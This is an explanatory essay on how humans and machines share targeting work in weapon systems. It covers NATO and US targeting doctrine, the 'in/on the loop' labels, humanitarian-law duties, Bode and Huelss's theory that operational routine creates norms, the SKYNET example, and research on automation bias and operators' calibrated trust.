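# Human-machine interaction in weapons and the norms on appropriate use of force

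## What do humans and machines each do in a weapon system?

Human-machine interaction in weapons is the way people and machines share the work of finding, choosing and attacking targets. For decades, warships and ground units have carried defensive systems, such as the American Phalanx gun and the Patriot missile battery, that can detect, track and fire at an incoming missile without a person's help. Newer software searches intelligence data for things to attack, and some drones can pick out the object they hit. Since 2014, governments have met under a United Nations weapons convention to discuss how much of this work a person must keep. Some scholars of international relations think armed forces set much of that standard through the way crews operate such weapons from day to day, often before diplomats have debated it.

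### One attack, from aims to assessment

A strike on a planned target comes at the end of a long staff process called the targeting cycle, which NATO and the United States each divide into six phases. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) describes the NATO version, based on its doctrine, courses and exercises Ekelhof attended, and conversations with more than fifty practitioners. The American manual, *JP 3-60* (2018), sets out nearly the same phases. Suppose a NATO force plans to bomb an ammunition depot on the edge of a town.

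Before the cycle starts, politicians in the North Atlantic Council, which represents the member states, decide that the alliance must intervene, set the aims and approve broad sets of targets, such as air defences or military stores. In phase one, the force commander turns these aims into military tasks and sets limits, including on harm to civilians. People do this work because it consists of deciding what the violence is meant to achieve.

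In phase two, the depot goes on a target list. Analysts can spend many months studying how the enemy's supply system fits together and where it is vulnerable. Staff then check that the building really held ammunition and still does, and ask whether an attack would serve the commander's aims, comply with the law and cause political trouble. A board that includes legal and political advisers discusses the case, and the commander approves, rejects or suspends it. Machines have a growing part in this phase. Software can search images for buildings or vehicles of a given kind and propose candidates for the list. Ekelhof estimates that intelligence staff do roughly 85 to 90 per cent of the work of targeting. The volume of material they face has also grown enormously, which is why new autonomous technologies seem to have entered the intelligence branch first.

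In phase three the staff match a weapon to the depot and estimate what else it would damage. Much of this work is calculation that programs have long done. Planners enter the target's size, shape and hardness and the height and angle of the bomb's approach, and a program returns the predicted effect or the number of weapons required. Another program, DCiDE, estimates the damage to the surroundings. The commander receives only an estimate, and *JP 3-60* forbids the staff from using a numerical process alone to decide on a strike that may kill civilians.

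The commander approves the final list in phase four and assigns the depot to, for example, the air component. In phase five, the unit that will fly the mission first plans it in more detail. The attack then follows steps that US forces call find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Sensors locate the depot, electronic systems help to confirm its identity and a guidance unit steers the bomb. The people involved check that the earlier decisions still hold, for example that no refugees have stopped beside the fence, and one of them releases the weapon. In phase six, analysts judge the result. A crater is easy to see on video, but harm to civilians may not be visible from the air, so someone may have to inspect the ground.

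By then, people have chosen the depot several times. Diplomats and campaigners usually speak of two critical functions, selecting a target and applying force to it, and they look for both inside the weapon. Ekelhof objects that selection happens largely in phase two, before launch, so a debate about weapons alone leaves out the software that shapes the target list. She is surely right about planned strikes on fixed objects.

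Ekelhof's point is weaker when the targeting process is shorter. *JP 3-60* has a separate procedure, dynamic targeting, for targets that turn up during operations, usually within the current 24 hours. The same general standards apply, but the staff may know less about the target before they strike it. Commanders can delegate the authority to attack to whichever post has the best information, and an aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons may complete most of the steps by itself after a much shorter approval. There is no elaborate process for stopping a missile seconds away from a ship, so Ekelhof leaves self-defence systems out of her analysis. Yet machines have long had the largest role in these systems, for which the planning cycle gives the least assurance of human involvement.

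### Automation, autonomy and advice

Engineers often separate automation from autonomy by how predictable a system is. An automated system is deterministic, meaning that it follows fixed rules and the same input yields the same output. An autonomous system has more latitude and is harder for its users to predict. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), adopts this distinction but warns that operators often cannot tell the two apart and may face much the same problems with either. She also mentions a second test, how far the system can operate without human interference. The two tests can classify the same weapon differently. For example, a naval gun that fires by fixed rules at anything fast and incoming is automated by the first test but highly autonomous by the second, because it requires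 little from its crew.

The debate on weapons mostly concerns human involvement. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) explains that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention. Artificial intelligence is not part of that definition. Some definitions are broad enough to include land mines, which do no computing.

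*Target profiles* (Moyes, 2019), a discussion paper for the British non-profit organisation Article 36, describes how such a weapon works. Sensors produce data about the surroundings, and the system analyses the data to determine what to do, which may include applying force without further human involvement. It compares the data with a target profile, a stored description of features such as heat, shape, movement or speed. The person who activates the weapon has therefore chosen a description and usually an area, and anything there that fits the description may become the target. As a result, this person may not know exactly what the weapon will strike, or when and where, according to a November 2026 explainer from the Turkish news outlet Anews.

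A decision support system gathers data and proposes a target or an action, but leaves the decision to a person. Puscas describes a system that uses machine learning to detect and classify a target and then shows the result to an operator, who can attack or decline. She does not consider the system itself autonomous, although some of its functions are. The distinction matters in law and diplomacy because many proposed rules apply only to autonomous weapons. The technical difference can be small, since both kinds of system could use the same recognition software and differ only in whether the process waits for a person. On some systems, this depends on the settings. Patriot and the Israeli rocket defence system Iron Dome can work in a fully automated mode, which implies that they can also work in others. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn therefore argue, in the Council on Foreign Relations'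 *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (2026), that lawmakers should ask how autonomous a weapon is rather than whether it is autonomous.

### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for degrees of human involvement refer to a loop, the circuit from sensing to acting. A human in the loop must approve each attack. A human on the loop supervises the weapon as it acts and can stop it. If the human is out of the loop, nobody can approve or stop its attacks once the weapon is active.

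Officials often use these labels, but Outlook India notes that they are not agreed legal categories. The degree of control depends on the design of the system, how a force deploys it and whether the operator can step in before the weapon strikes. The label "in the loop" doesn't show how much time an operator has or what they know. It applies both to an officer who approves the ammunition depot as a target after weeks of staff work, with a lawyer present, and to one who has twenty seconds to accept or refuse a marked shape on a screen and cannot find out why the software marked it.

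The "in the loop" and "on the loop" labels also leave out the operator's authority. A pilot who releases a bomb on an approved target is in the loop in the sense that nothing falls unless the pilot acts, but a commander put the target on the list, and the pilot may have little standing to reopen that choice. An operator on the loop may have a button that stops the weapon but orders not to press it without permission. It is also not always clear which label fits. Ekelhof describes aircraft whose crew flicks a "consent" switch at the start of the mission, after which the aircraft automatically releases flares and other countermeasures at the first sign of jamming. Whether the crew has approved each release or none of them depends on what counts as approval. Flares are relatively harmless, but a crew could authorise a weapon in the same way.

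Official usage is just as loose. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without publishing it. According to Bloomberg's account, carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* (2026), the doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", where a human initiates actions, and foresees systems in which AI initiates them while humans monitor. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions", so the extent of human involvement largely depends on which decisions count as critical.

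Experts disagree about when a person must exercise judgement. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, argues that a force may in many situations lawfully use weapons that perform targeting tasks without direct human input, provided that it follows steps like NATO's and that humans decide when and how to employ the system under the conditions at the time. On this view, a person can exercise judgement fully before launch. The argument is strongest for a short attack in an area that contains little besides military objects, and it weakens over time as the commander's information about the area goes out of date. Puscas, drawing on earlier work by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, counts limits on the weapon (such as the types of target it may attack) and on where it is used as forms of control, alongside interaction during the attack. The loop labels cover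 only that interaction. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020), in *The Human Element In Decisions About The Use Of Force*, likewise spread the human role over strategic, operational and tactical levels. Their introduction, reprinted on the website Digital Watch, reports wide agreement that control should mean more than a chance to abort an attack at the last moment, but there was no agreement on what more it should mean.

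### What the law asks an attacker to judge

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already governs all these weapons. Its targeting rules determine, in the words of the ICRC's online casebook, "against whom and under what circumstances" a party may use force. They place three duties on an attacker.

Distinction requires the attacker to direct force only at combatants and military objectives. For the depot, this means judging whether the building serves the enemy's forces now. A machine may recognise an incoming missile very reliably by its outline, but the outline of a warehouse or a lorry may not show what people are using it for, which determines whether it is a military objective.

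Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The damage estimate from phase three covers the expected harm. The military advantage is the value of destroying the depot at this point in the campaign, and no common unit exists for comparing that value with civilian lives. Someone has to judge whether the harm would be excessive, and that judgement can become outdated if, for example, children arrive at a school near the depot in the morning.

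Precaution requires an attacker to do what is feasible to spare civilians. This includes verifying the target, choosing a weapon and a time of day that reduce the danger, and calling off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not what it seemed. What is feasible depends on the time and information available, so a force that buys faster weapons or assigns fewer people to monitor the screens changes what its operators can feasibly check.

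### Norms and legal rules

A norm is a shared standard of behaviour that the members of a group regard as appropriate, though outsiders may find it appalling. It can exist without the formal source and legal consequences that a legal rule has. A legal rule comes from either a treaty that states have accepted or a custom that they recognise as law. On the road, for example, the law sets the speed limit, but drivers share a sense of what speed is acceptable, often a higher one, and will tailgate anyone who keeps to the limit.

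Targeting leaves much room for standards of this kind. No treaty says how long an operator must study a screen before approving a strike, or how many proposals one officer may handle in an hour. The book chapter *The law of targeting's mechanisation and objectivisation* describes many of the legal provisions as open-textured and highly context-dependent, and argues that the law itself is changing as armed forces adopt AI. Doctrine such as *JP 3-60* fills some of the gaps, but only for one country's forces, and routine may fill more. The scholar Hendrik Huelss uses the term "procedural norms" for standards that grow out of ordinary ways of operating.

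Diplomats have argued over phrases such as "meaningful human control", which Article 36 put forward in 2013. Anews reports that in November 2026 the states in the UN weapons convention gave their experts another two years to work on an instrument and left open whether it would be legally binding. Meanwhile, armed forces are buying these weapons, training crews on them and firing them. Who decides what human role is enough, and by what process?

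## How can the way a weapon is operated create a norm?

Scholars have mostly looked for the origin of international norms in public debate, for example at UN conferences. Huelss (2019), in *Deciding on Appropriate Use of Force*, looks at the armed forces instead. He argues that when people settle into a routine of working with machines, that routine establishes how much human control counts as enough.

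### From what is normal to what is right

Huelss distinguishes three types of norm. Legal norms formally set out what states and soldiers may not do. Ethical norms prescribe what is morally right, and governments have codified fewer of them. Procedural norms concern the proper way to carry out a task within an organisation. Some appear in manuals and training courses, but Huelss thinks people more often develop them where no precise guidelines exist, or by departing from existing ones. A procedural norm may well agree with law and morality, but people follow it chiefly because it serves the organisation's purposes.

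Huelss examines how behaviour can shape norms. Once a way of using force has become normal, in the statistical sense that most people use it, people may treat it as the appropriate way and later read legal and ethical norms in its light. This reverses the usual view, in which politicians deliberate and agree on a rule, soldiers apply it, and what soldiers normally do comes to match what the rule requires. *Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Practical Normativity/Normality* (Bode and Huelss, 2024) distinguishes normality, meaning what is typical or average, from normativity, meaning what is just or ought to be done. It draws on the philosopher Michel Foucault, who separated the effect of legal norms from the way people derive a norm from an average, such as the middle of a bell curve.

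Suppose an army buys a system to defend a base against small drones. The designers make the screen show one marked object at a time and give the crew fifteen seconds to accept or refuse an attack. Instructors teach crews to accept unless something looks plainly wrong, because hesitation could get people killed. After a year the crews accept nearly everything, and an officer who wants a minute to check seems slow. The army then asks for the same fifteen seconds in its next weapon, which attacks vehicles. Abroad, the government cites the older system as an example of good human control. Fifteen seconds has become a standard, though it began as a technical convenience and nobody decided that it was long enough to judge whether to kill someone.

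Huelss thinks that technology makes certain practices possible but does not dictate them. People still have to adopt them, and the army could have taught its crews to refuse when in doubt. But he thinks modern weapons make doubt harder, because the crews of fighter jets and drones rely on what the system shows them and have no outside source that would give them reason to question it. Yet he notes that hardly anyone contests this weakened form of control.

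### Design, training and operation

Bode (2023), in *Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity*, traces such norms to the practices of designing weapons, training people to use them and operating them. In this literature, a practice is a patterned way of doing things in a social setting. Bode says these practices take place at "sites unseen", away from the public eye. She finds that practices around weapons with autonomous functions have reduced the human role in specific decisions to use force, and that the people involved have come to see this smaller role as appropriate and normal.

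Engineers who design a weapon have to settle questions that look technical but have moral content. One example in Bode and Huelss's 2024 essay is the target profile. A broad profile misses fewer real targets, but it also covers more things that nobody meant to attack. Whoever sets its width chooses an acceptable rate of mistakes before any commander considers an actual attack. Designers also bring their own priorities to the work. Bode and Huelss cite a survey by Abeba Birhane and colleagues of 100 highly cited machine-learning papers, in which values such as performance and efficiency far outranked the needs of society or possible harms.

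A weapon's design shapes how its crews behave through the training they receive. For example, a British inquiry into the 2003 shooting down of a Tornado jet by an American Patriot battery noted that Patriot crews are trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Crews repeat what they have learned every day, and newcomers learn it as the way the job is done.

A useful routine can acquire moral weight. Bode and Huelss (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, describe a shift from a "logic of consequences", in which people ask what works, to a "logic of appropriateness", in which they ask what is proper. They borrow the terms from the organisation theorists James March and Johan Olsen. For example, a remotely operated weapon has to send its data to a person, wait for a decision and receive the command, which takes time and exposes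 the radio link to interference. An officer may first cut the delay because it is dangerous, and later come to see the delay itself as poor soldiering.

The public sometimes approves of a practice for reasons close to the military's own. Drones keep a country's troops out of danger, which is efficient for the force and popular at home. In a 2013 poll that Bode and Huelss cite, 75 per cent of American voters approved of drone strikes on people and other targets deemed a threat to the United States. The poll can't show that using drones produced the approval, and it didn't measure how much control the voters expected a person to have, but it makes it easier to see how a military preference could become general opinion. Bode and Huelss add that once one state gains an advantage from such weapons, its rivals and allies will feel pressure to follow.

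Procedural norms can also favour human control. Armed forces depend on command, and many officers dislike the idea of handing it to a machine. Bode and Huelss note that the US military cancelled several autonomous weapon programmes after considerable investment, and they quote a 2007 study by Barry Watts on "a cultural disinclination to turn attack decisions over to software algorithms". The theory alone therefore does not predict whether routine practice will strengthen or weaken human control. Bode and Huelss expect the pressure towards autonomy to prevail, but this forecast depends on their estimate of autonomy's military advantages, so someone could accept the theory and reject the forecast.

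### SKYNET and the statistical target

The main example in Huelss's article is SKYNET, a surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA). According to Huelss, it applied machine learning to the data of 55 million mobile phone users in Pakistan. The software used metadata, such as call logs and movements, to work out how most of these people behaved and to pick out unusual patterns. Its results were supposed to inform the American practice of targeted killing. Michael Hayden, a former director of both the NSA and the CIA, has said, "We kill people based on metadata." Some of the targeted killings were "signature strikes", in which US forces attacked people for suspicious patterns of behaviour without having identified them.

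SKYNET flagged Ahmad Zaidan, a journalist for Al Jazeera, as a possible member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood because of his travel patterns and call logs. His investigative work in Pakistan made his behavior unusual for a phone user there.

According to Huelss, SKYNET shows a change in how people become targets. A force would ordinarily first define what kind of person it may attack, then look for evidence that someone fits the definition. In his reading, no one defined the target in advance for SKYNET. The software searched for deviations from the average, and an anomaly in the data replaced the definition. Because suspicion depends on the average, the same journey may become suspicious when millions of other people change their habits, even if the traveller has done nothing new and no government has altered a rule. The number of people listed also depends on the cut-off. Out of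 55 million users, such a program would list 550 people if it flagged one in every 100,000, and 5,500 if it flagged one in 10,000. Someone has to choose the cut-off, because international law does not set one.

The example supports the theory less directly than Huelss suggests. The leaked document he cites is titled "SKYNET: Courier Detection via Machine Learning", which suggests that analysts were looking for couriers, a category that people had chosen beforehand. If so, the statistical pattern took the place of evidence that a person was a courier, but humans still decided that couriers were of interest. Zaidan's case would be just as alarming, but the software would have played a smaller part in defining who was of interest.

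Evidence that SKYNET flagged people is also not enough to show that it created a norm. Bode and Huelss accept in their 2024 essay that SKYNET did not automate the decision to kill. A standard of human control would show in what analysts and commanders did after a person was flagged, for example in how high a score had to be before they acted on it and how much they checked. Huelss's account does not cover this. Part of the problem is that "normal" can mean either the average behaviour of Pakistani phone users or the routine of the Americans who watched them. The 2024 essay distinguishes the settings that mark some behaviour as abnormal from the repeated cooperation with a machine that comes to seem acceptable. SKYNET illustrates such settings well, but a claim about human control needs evidence of that repeated cooperation.

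Huelss sometimes goes further and writes that machines create norms. *Norms Are What Machines Make of Them* (Huelss, 2019) argues that autonomous weapons present a particular version of reality and thereby define procedural norms, which tend to replace political decisions on when, how and why to use force. This wording seems too strong. As the 2024 essay itself notes, much of what looks like a machine's agency is human work that is no longer visible, such as writing the model, choosing its parameters and labelling its data. It is safer to say that people set standards through machines, often without noticing.

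### Persuasion, custom and routine

The best-known account of how norms arise comes from the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink. In 1998 they described "norm entrepreneurs", often campaigners, who try to convince a critical mass of states to embrace a new norm. Nina Tannenwald's work on the prohibition against using nuclear weapons belongs to the same broad school, constructivism, which studies how shared ideas shape what states do.

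Bode and Huelss think this school has overlooked how soldiers first arrive at an acceptable way of using a weapon. Its members study public arguments, which often begin only after armies have used the weapon. They also concentrate on fundamental norms such as human rights. Antje Wiener, for instance, ranks norms from fundamental ones down to standardised procedures, which attract the least ethical dispute in her scheme. Bode and Huelss argue that procedures may have more influence if nobody argues about them, because they determine what a fundamental norm means in practice.

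They therefore judge conduct in two spheres. Legal-public appropriateness covers lawfulness, accountability and what citizens expect. Procedural-organisational appropriateness covers efficiency, discipline, obedience to orders and survival. In the invented army, an operator who accepts every marked object within fifteen seconds fully meets the procedural standard but may have verified nothing. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms*, Bode and Huelss (2022) call it "silent norm-making" when the procedural standard starts to displace the public one without any open decision.

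Practice becomes customary international law only when states act in a general and consistent way and believe that the law requires or allows what they do. Bode (2023), in *Contesting Use of Force Norms Through Technological Practices*, distinguishes "state practice" in this legal sense from "state practices" in the sociological sense, which include patterned conduct that nobody connects with the law. The fifteen-second rule would meet neither condition for custom. Only a few forces might own the weapon, and their crews would accept targets quickly because the drill requires it.

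The United States, for example, has defended some of its drone strikes by arguing that the country where the target was hiding was "unwilling or unable" to deal with the threat. Bode does not think this has become custom, since the practice is neither uniform nor widespread and does not reflect a consistent legal belief. She and Huelss nevertheless argue that years of drone strikes have created a status quo that is now harder to challenge. The comparison with custom helps their case here because it shows that conduct can have political effects without qualifying as custom.

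Bode distinguishes the legal order from a wider normative order. The legal order consists of treaties, other formal standards and established custom. The normative order also includes accepted interpretations of those standards and unwritten ideas about what is appropriate or efficient. Law restrains states more when the two orders match. When they diverge, "contested areas" emerge in which states no longer agree on what the law requires.

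A procedural norm could change the effect of a legal rule without changing its wording. For example, the law requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify a target. If most armed forces gave their operators fifteen seconds to do this, a military lawyer asked what was feasible might well use fifteen seconds as the standard. This seems plausible, but only legal advice or the findings of investigations could confirm that it has happened.

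### When diplomats take notice

Public debate also produces norms about autonomous weapons. Bode, writing for the Hague research centre HCSS (2025), says that the need for a sufficient level of human control has become a recognised principle across various international initiatives. The principle does not specify how much control is sufficient, and one readily available answer is the level operators have over existing weapons. Bode's study of "sites unseen" finds that participants in the UN expert talks ignored this answer, distanced themselves from it or endorsed it, but did not scrutinise it.

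Bode and Huelss describe four ways in which public debate and military routine can interact. In "negative acknowledgement", participants in the debate draw attention to the harm a practice does, which makes the practice most likely to change. Land mines seem to be an example. Armies used anti-personnel mines widely from the Second World War on, public discussion of them began only in the 1970s, and a treaty banned them in 1997. "Positive acknowledgement" has the opposite effect, because soldiers and engineers who hear diplomats approve of a practice will probably continue it with more confidence. In a "collision", some states accept a new standard while others carry on as before. Bode and Huelss mention nuclear weapons, where the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 and a ban treaty of 2021 have different members. Finally, participants may ignore the practice, in which case it is unlikely to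 change much.

They say the effect of even a critical debate depends on whether its outcome is legally binding and on how states verify and implement it.

### Norm, habit or necessity?

Bode accepts that some practices never produce a norm. She says that a practice carries more weight if many actors perform it, and that it also matters who they are. In their 2018 article, she and Huelss say that standards become procedural norms when they are widespread. Neither criterion is enough to identify a norm. Every crew on a night shift may drink coffee, but that is only a habit, because nobody objects if an operator drinks tea. People reveal a norm when they object to a departure from it or expect an explanation. If commanders reprimand an officer for taking a full minute instead of fifteen seconds, even on a quiet day, the fifteen seconds have become a norm.

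Necessity is harder to rule out as an explanation. A crew may decide in fifteen seconds because the drone will arrive in sixteen, whatever the crew thinks about human control. If the army keeps the short approval time for slow targets, or carries it over to a weapon that attacks parked lorries, necessity no longer explains the choice. The difficulty for the theory is that the automated weapons with the longest record are defensive systems, whose crews often have very little time, so necessity could explain how they are operated.

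Calling a weak form of control a norm does not mean approving of it. In an interview in *How AI is reshaping the rules of war* (Ruigrok, 2026), Bode gives slavery as an example of a former norm that people now condemn. It also matters whose norm it is, because evidence of a norm among one battery's crews does not establish one within the US Army or internationally. Huelss points out that the Patriot crew of 2003 escaped blame because it had followed procedure, which is fair evidence of a standard inside one military organisation. An international norm would require the same standard in forces that do not share equipment and instructors, or officials who appeal to it when they deal with other governments. Allies who bought the same system may act alike only because they took the same training course.

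Some history already counts against a strong version of the theory. Bode and Huelss's book notes that states banned blinding laser weapons before these became fully operational, so debate can come before use. The land mine treaty shows that states can also ban a weapon after decades of use. The weaker claim, that the way a weapon is operated often creates a norm, could also be wrong. If several countries operated the same weapon under different national rules, and their crews' roles differed in line with those rules, deliberation would be guiding practice, as the older accounts hold. It would also count against the theory if armies regularly set new standards for each new weapon and carried nothing over from the previous one.

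A rival explanation is that practice and diplomacy have a common cause. A government that wants a military advantage has reason to automate its weapons and to resist limits on them. Its practice and its diplomatic positions would then match even if neither had influenced the other. To show that practice has an effect of its own, a researcher would have to find officials who changed their view of adequate control after working with a system, or a standard that remained in place after the military advantage that led to its adoption was gone.

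The four patterns of interaction do not help much here because they cover silence, praise, criticism and partial compliance, and almost any outcome fits one of them. They do imply that practice should change most after public criticism and least after silence, which can be tested.

Commander Jason Highley of the US Navy reviewed the 2022 book *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms* for Air University Press, in a review of the same title. He regards the idea of procedural norms as a novel contribution, but he disputes the book's case studies of air defence failures and objects to its theory on several grounds. He complains that the book treats procedural norms as less legitimate than deliberated ones. He argues that the faith in technical fixes it criticises is itself a procedural norm, one that aims to reduce human error faster than public debate can. He would take the book's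 call for more deliberation more seriously if it had first demonstrated the dangers of doing without it.

Highley is right that the theory cannot show that deliberated norms are better. It describes where standards come from, and a standard that crews developed by themselves could be wiser than one that diplomats negotiated. Bode and Huelss need a separate argument. Huelss's 2019 article on appropriate force contains the beginning of one, which is that as machines and procedures define the proper use of force, it becomes less subject to political and legal accountability. In their 2024 essay, which is not a formal reply to Highley, Bode and Huelss are open about their political purpose. They call for closer scrutiny of hidden practices and say that public deliberation remains vital.

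Highley's other main complaint in the Air University Press review is more damaging. The book's theory concerns norms that arise outside the law, yet it relies heavily on UN meetings and court rulings, which Highley thinks obscures the supposed links between the legal and organisational spheres. He suspects the book relies on them because unspoken norms become explicit in legal debates. Bode's account of her methods largely supports his criticism. Ruigrok reports that her team cannot watch Russian or Chinese exercises. It attends UN meetings, talks informally with officials and experts, reads manufacturers' brochures and compares military systems with similar civilian ones. A brochure may describe what a weapon can do, but it is a poor guide to how a tired crew uses it. Major failures have produced more detailed reports, which are useful but may not represent routine operation.

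Highley also compares the book's many paired concepts to a Jenga tower that wobbles as pieces are added or removed. Bode and Huelss concede part of this point in their 2024 essay, writing that normality and normativity are usually impossible to separate in empirical work and that the distinction is mainly a tool for analysis. This seriously weakens their theory, because its central claim is that one can turn into the other. Researchers who want to confirm that claim will need records of how particular crews worked and how their superiors judged them, ideally from before and after a routine became established.

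## Why do operators trust automated targeting too much or too little?

Operators seem able to err by trusting a machine too much or too little, sometimes with the same machine. A crew may accept nearly every target its system marks because that is the norm in its unit, because the system is right nearly every time, or because the crew has stopped checking it. An outsider who sees only the approvals can't tell which. Since at least the 1990s, psychologists have studied how people come to rely on machines without checking them, often using pilots as subjects. More recently, political scientists have run experiments on military tasks.

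### How people stop checking

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that it causes. In an error of commission, the operator acts on wrong advice, for example by firing at an airliner that the system has marked as hostile. Such errors mostly endanger the people fired on. In an error of omission, the operator does nothing because the system raised no alarm, even though an attacker was visible on another screen. This mostly endangers the operator's own side.

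Complacency is closely related. An operator who has seen a system get 500 tracks right has good reason to expect it to get the next one right, and checking is tedious and almost never finds a mistake. When the system does make one, the operator may only be glancing at the screen. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more errors of this kind with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. A more accurate system may still lead to fewer mistakes overall, but its users become worse at catching those that remain.

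Operators can also lose situational awareness, their grasp of what is happening around them and what is likely to happen next. An operator who sorts aircraft by hand knows where each one came from and which ones answered the radio. If software does the sorting, the operator sees only the resulting symbols and, when something goes wrong, has a few seconds to work out the history behind one of them. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) summarizes earlier research finding that people who move from making decisions to monitoring a machine can lose track of the situation and find it harder to step in.

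Time pressure makes all of this worse, because checking an alert takes time and accepting it takes hardly any. Jungherr and colleagues warn that military oversight may therefore become "more formal than meaningful in practice". An operator with fifteen seconds may know that the system makes mistakes but have no way to find out whether this alert is one of them, so teaching the operator to be more sceptical wouldn't help much.

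Some people trust automated systems too little. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes algorithm aversion, in which people prefer their own judgement to an algorithm's even when the evidence favours the algorithm. It cites research showing that people distrust a system more once it has failed, even if it is normally very reliable. Operators may ignore or switch off a system that often raises false alarms, which is known as disuse. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) describes a less obvious form, in which soldiers keep the machine running but interfere with it so often that they lose its benefit.

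Writers on military AI worry more about automation bias than about aversion. Kahn and colleagues attribute this partly to people's tendency to blame harmful action more than harmful inaction. But distrust can also lead to a wrongful attack. For example, they write that the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* rejected a correct identification by its Aegis combat system before shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

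### How much trust is right?

Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the machine is in a given situation. Lushenko uses a looser definition, the decision to use a technology because one perceives that it will reliably perform as expected, and notes that some scholars call this calibrated trust. By his definition, an operator who relies on a bad system because they believe it is good would have calibrated trust, even though a commander should worry about such an operator.

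Whether operators trust a machine too much or too little also depends on what they trust it to do. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, adopts Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman's distinction between performance trust, which concerns whether something is reliable and capable, and moral trust, which concerns whether it is sincere and ethical. Wood points out that a targeting system might very reliably find enemy vehicles and guide weapons into them without ever taking account of the civilians nearby. An operator who rightly trusts such a system to recognize vehicles could still be badly wrong to treat its marking of a target as a sign that the attack is lawful.

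Even for recognition alone, the right amount of trust is hard to judge. In a hypothetical example, an air defence system tracks 1,000 aircraft, of which 10 are hostile. It flags 95 per cent of the hostile aircraft and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other 990. On average, that makes 9.5 true alerts and 19.8 false ones, so only about 32 per cent of its alerts are right. The manufacturer could still truthfully advertise 98 per cent accuracy, because the system classifies about 980 of the 1,000 aircraft correctly, nearly all of them harmless aircraft that it does not flag.

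An operator with calibrated trust would therefore rely on the system more when it does not flag an aircraft than when it does. An unflagged aircraft has about a one in 2,000 chance of being hostile, while a flagged one is still more likely to be harmless than hostile. An operator who remembers only the advertised 98 per cent will trust the alerts too much, and one who remembers only that two out of three alerts were false may start to ignore them all, including the 9.5 that were true.

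The table shows what a human reviewer of the alerts could add, in averages per 1,000 aircraft.

| What the reviewer does | Hostile aircraft approved for attack | Harmless aircraft approved for attack | Share of approvals that are right | Hostile aircraft missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves every alert | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32% | 0.5 |
| Rejects half of the false alerts and a tenth of the true ones | 8.55 | 9.9 | 46% | 1.45 |
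| Rejects a tenth of the false alerts and a tenth of the true ones | 8.55 | 17.8 | 32% | 1.45 |
| Rejects nine tenths of the false alerts and a tenth of the true ones | 8.55 | 2.0 | 81% | 1.45 |

If a reviewer approves every alert, 32 per cent of the approved alerts are true. If the reviewer rejects half of the false alerts and a tenth of the true ones, that share rises to about 46 per cent. This halves the number of harmless aircraft attacked, but more than half of the approvals are still wrong, and almost three times as many hostile aircraft get through.

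A reviewer who has only the system's own data may not do even that well. The false alerts come from harmless aircraft that look hostile in the data, such as an airliner that has left its route and whose transponder has failed. A reviewer who sees the same speed, height and missing signal will probably find the alert convincing too. In the worst case the reviewer rejects true and false alerts at the same rate, as in the third row. The share of correct approvals then stays at 32 per cent, and the only effect of the review is that more attackers get through. This result illustrates Huelss's concern about crews who see only what the system shows them. A reviewer who can call the aircraft by radio or look up its flight plan has information the system did not use, and might come closer to the fourth row.

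The right level of trust also changes with the situation. Suppose a large attack begins and 100 of the next 1,000 aircraft are hostile. With the same error rates, the system now raises 95 true alerts and 18 false ones, so 84 per cent of its alerts are right. Doubts that were sensible the day before could now get people killed. A drill in which crews accept every alert unless it looks plainly wrong requires the same trust on both days. If that drill becomes a norm, crews may keep to it on quiet days, when it does the most harm to people who pose no threat.

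### Experiments with civilians

Horowitz and Kahn ran by far the largest experiment, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of a pictured aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or to an adversary. They first did five untimed practice rounds and learned after each whether they had been right. In the next ten rounds, they saw only part of the aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to answer. An adviser then usually recommended an answer, and participants could change theirs. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was a human analyst or an AI algorithm, whether they described it as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was correct.

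Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an algorithm, the probability of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 per cent among those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect here, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate what they know. Confidence in one's own ability also mattered. People who had got every practice round wrong switched after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, while those with a perfect score did so 18 per cent of the time. Describing the algorithm as extensively tested made less difference, raising switching by less than two percentage points.

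The curve is fairly shallow, and it shows how much people relied on the advice but not whether they were right to, because a switch to a correct answer counted the same as a switch to a wrong one. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, when guessing would have produced 2.5. Someone who can barely tell the aircraft apart has little to lose by taking advice, so calling this a bias seems harsh. Horowitz and Kahn's accuracy data support their claim better. Among people who had done poorly in practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rose from around 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased.

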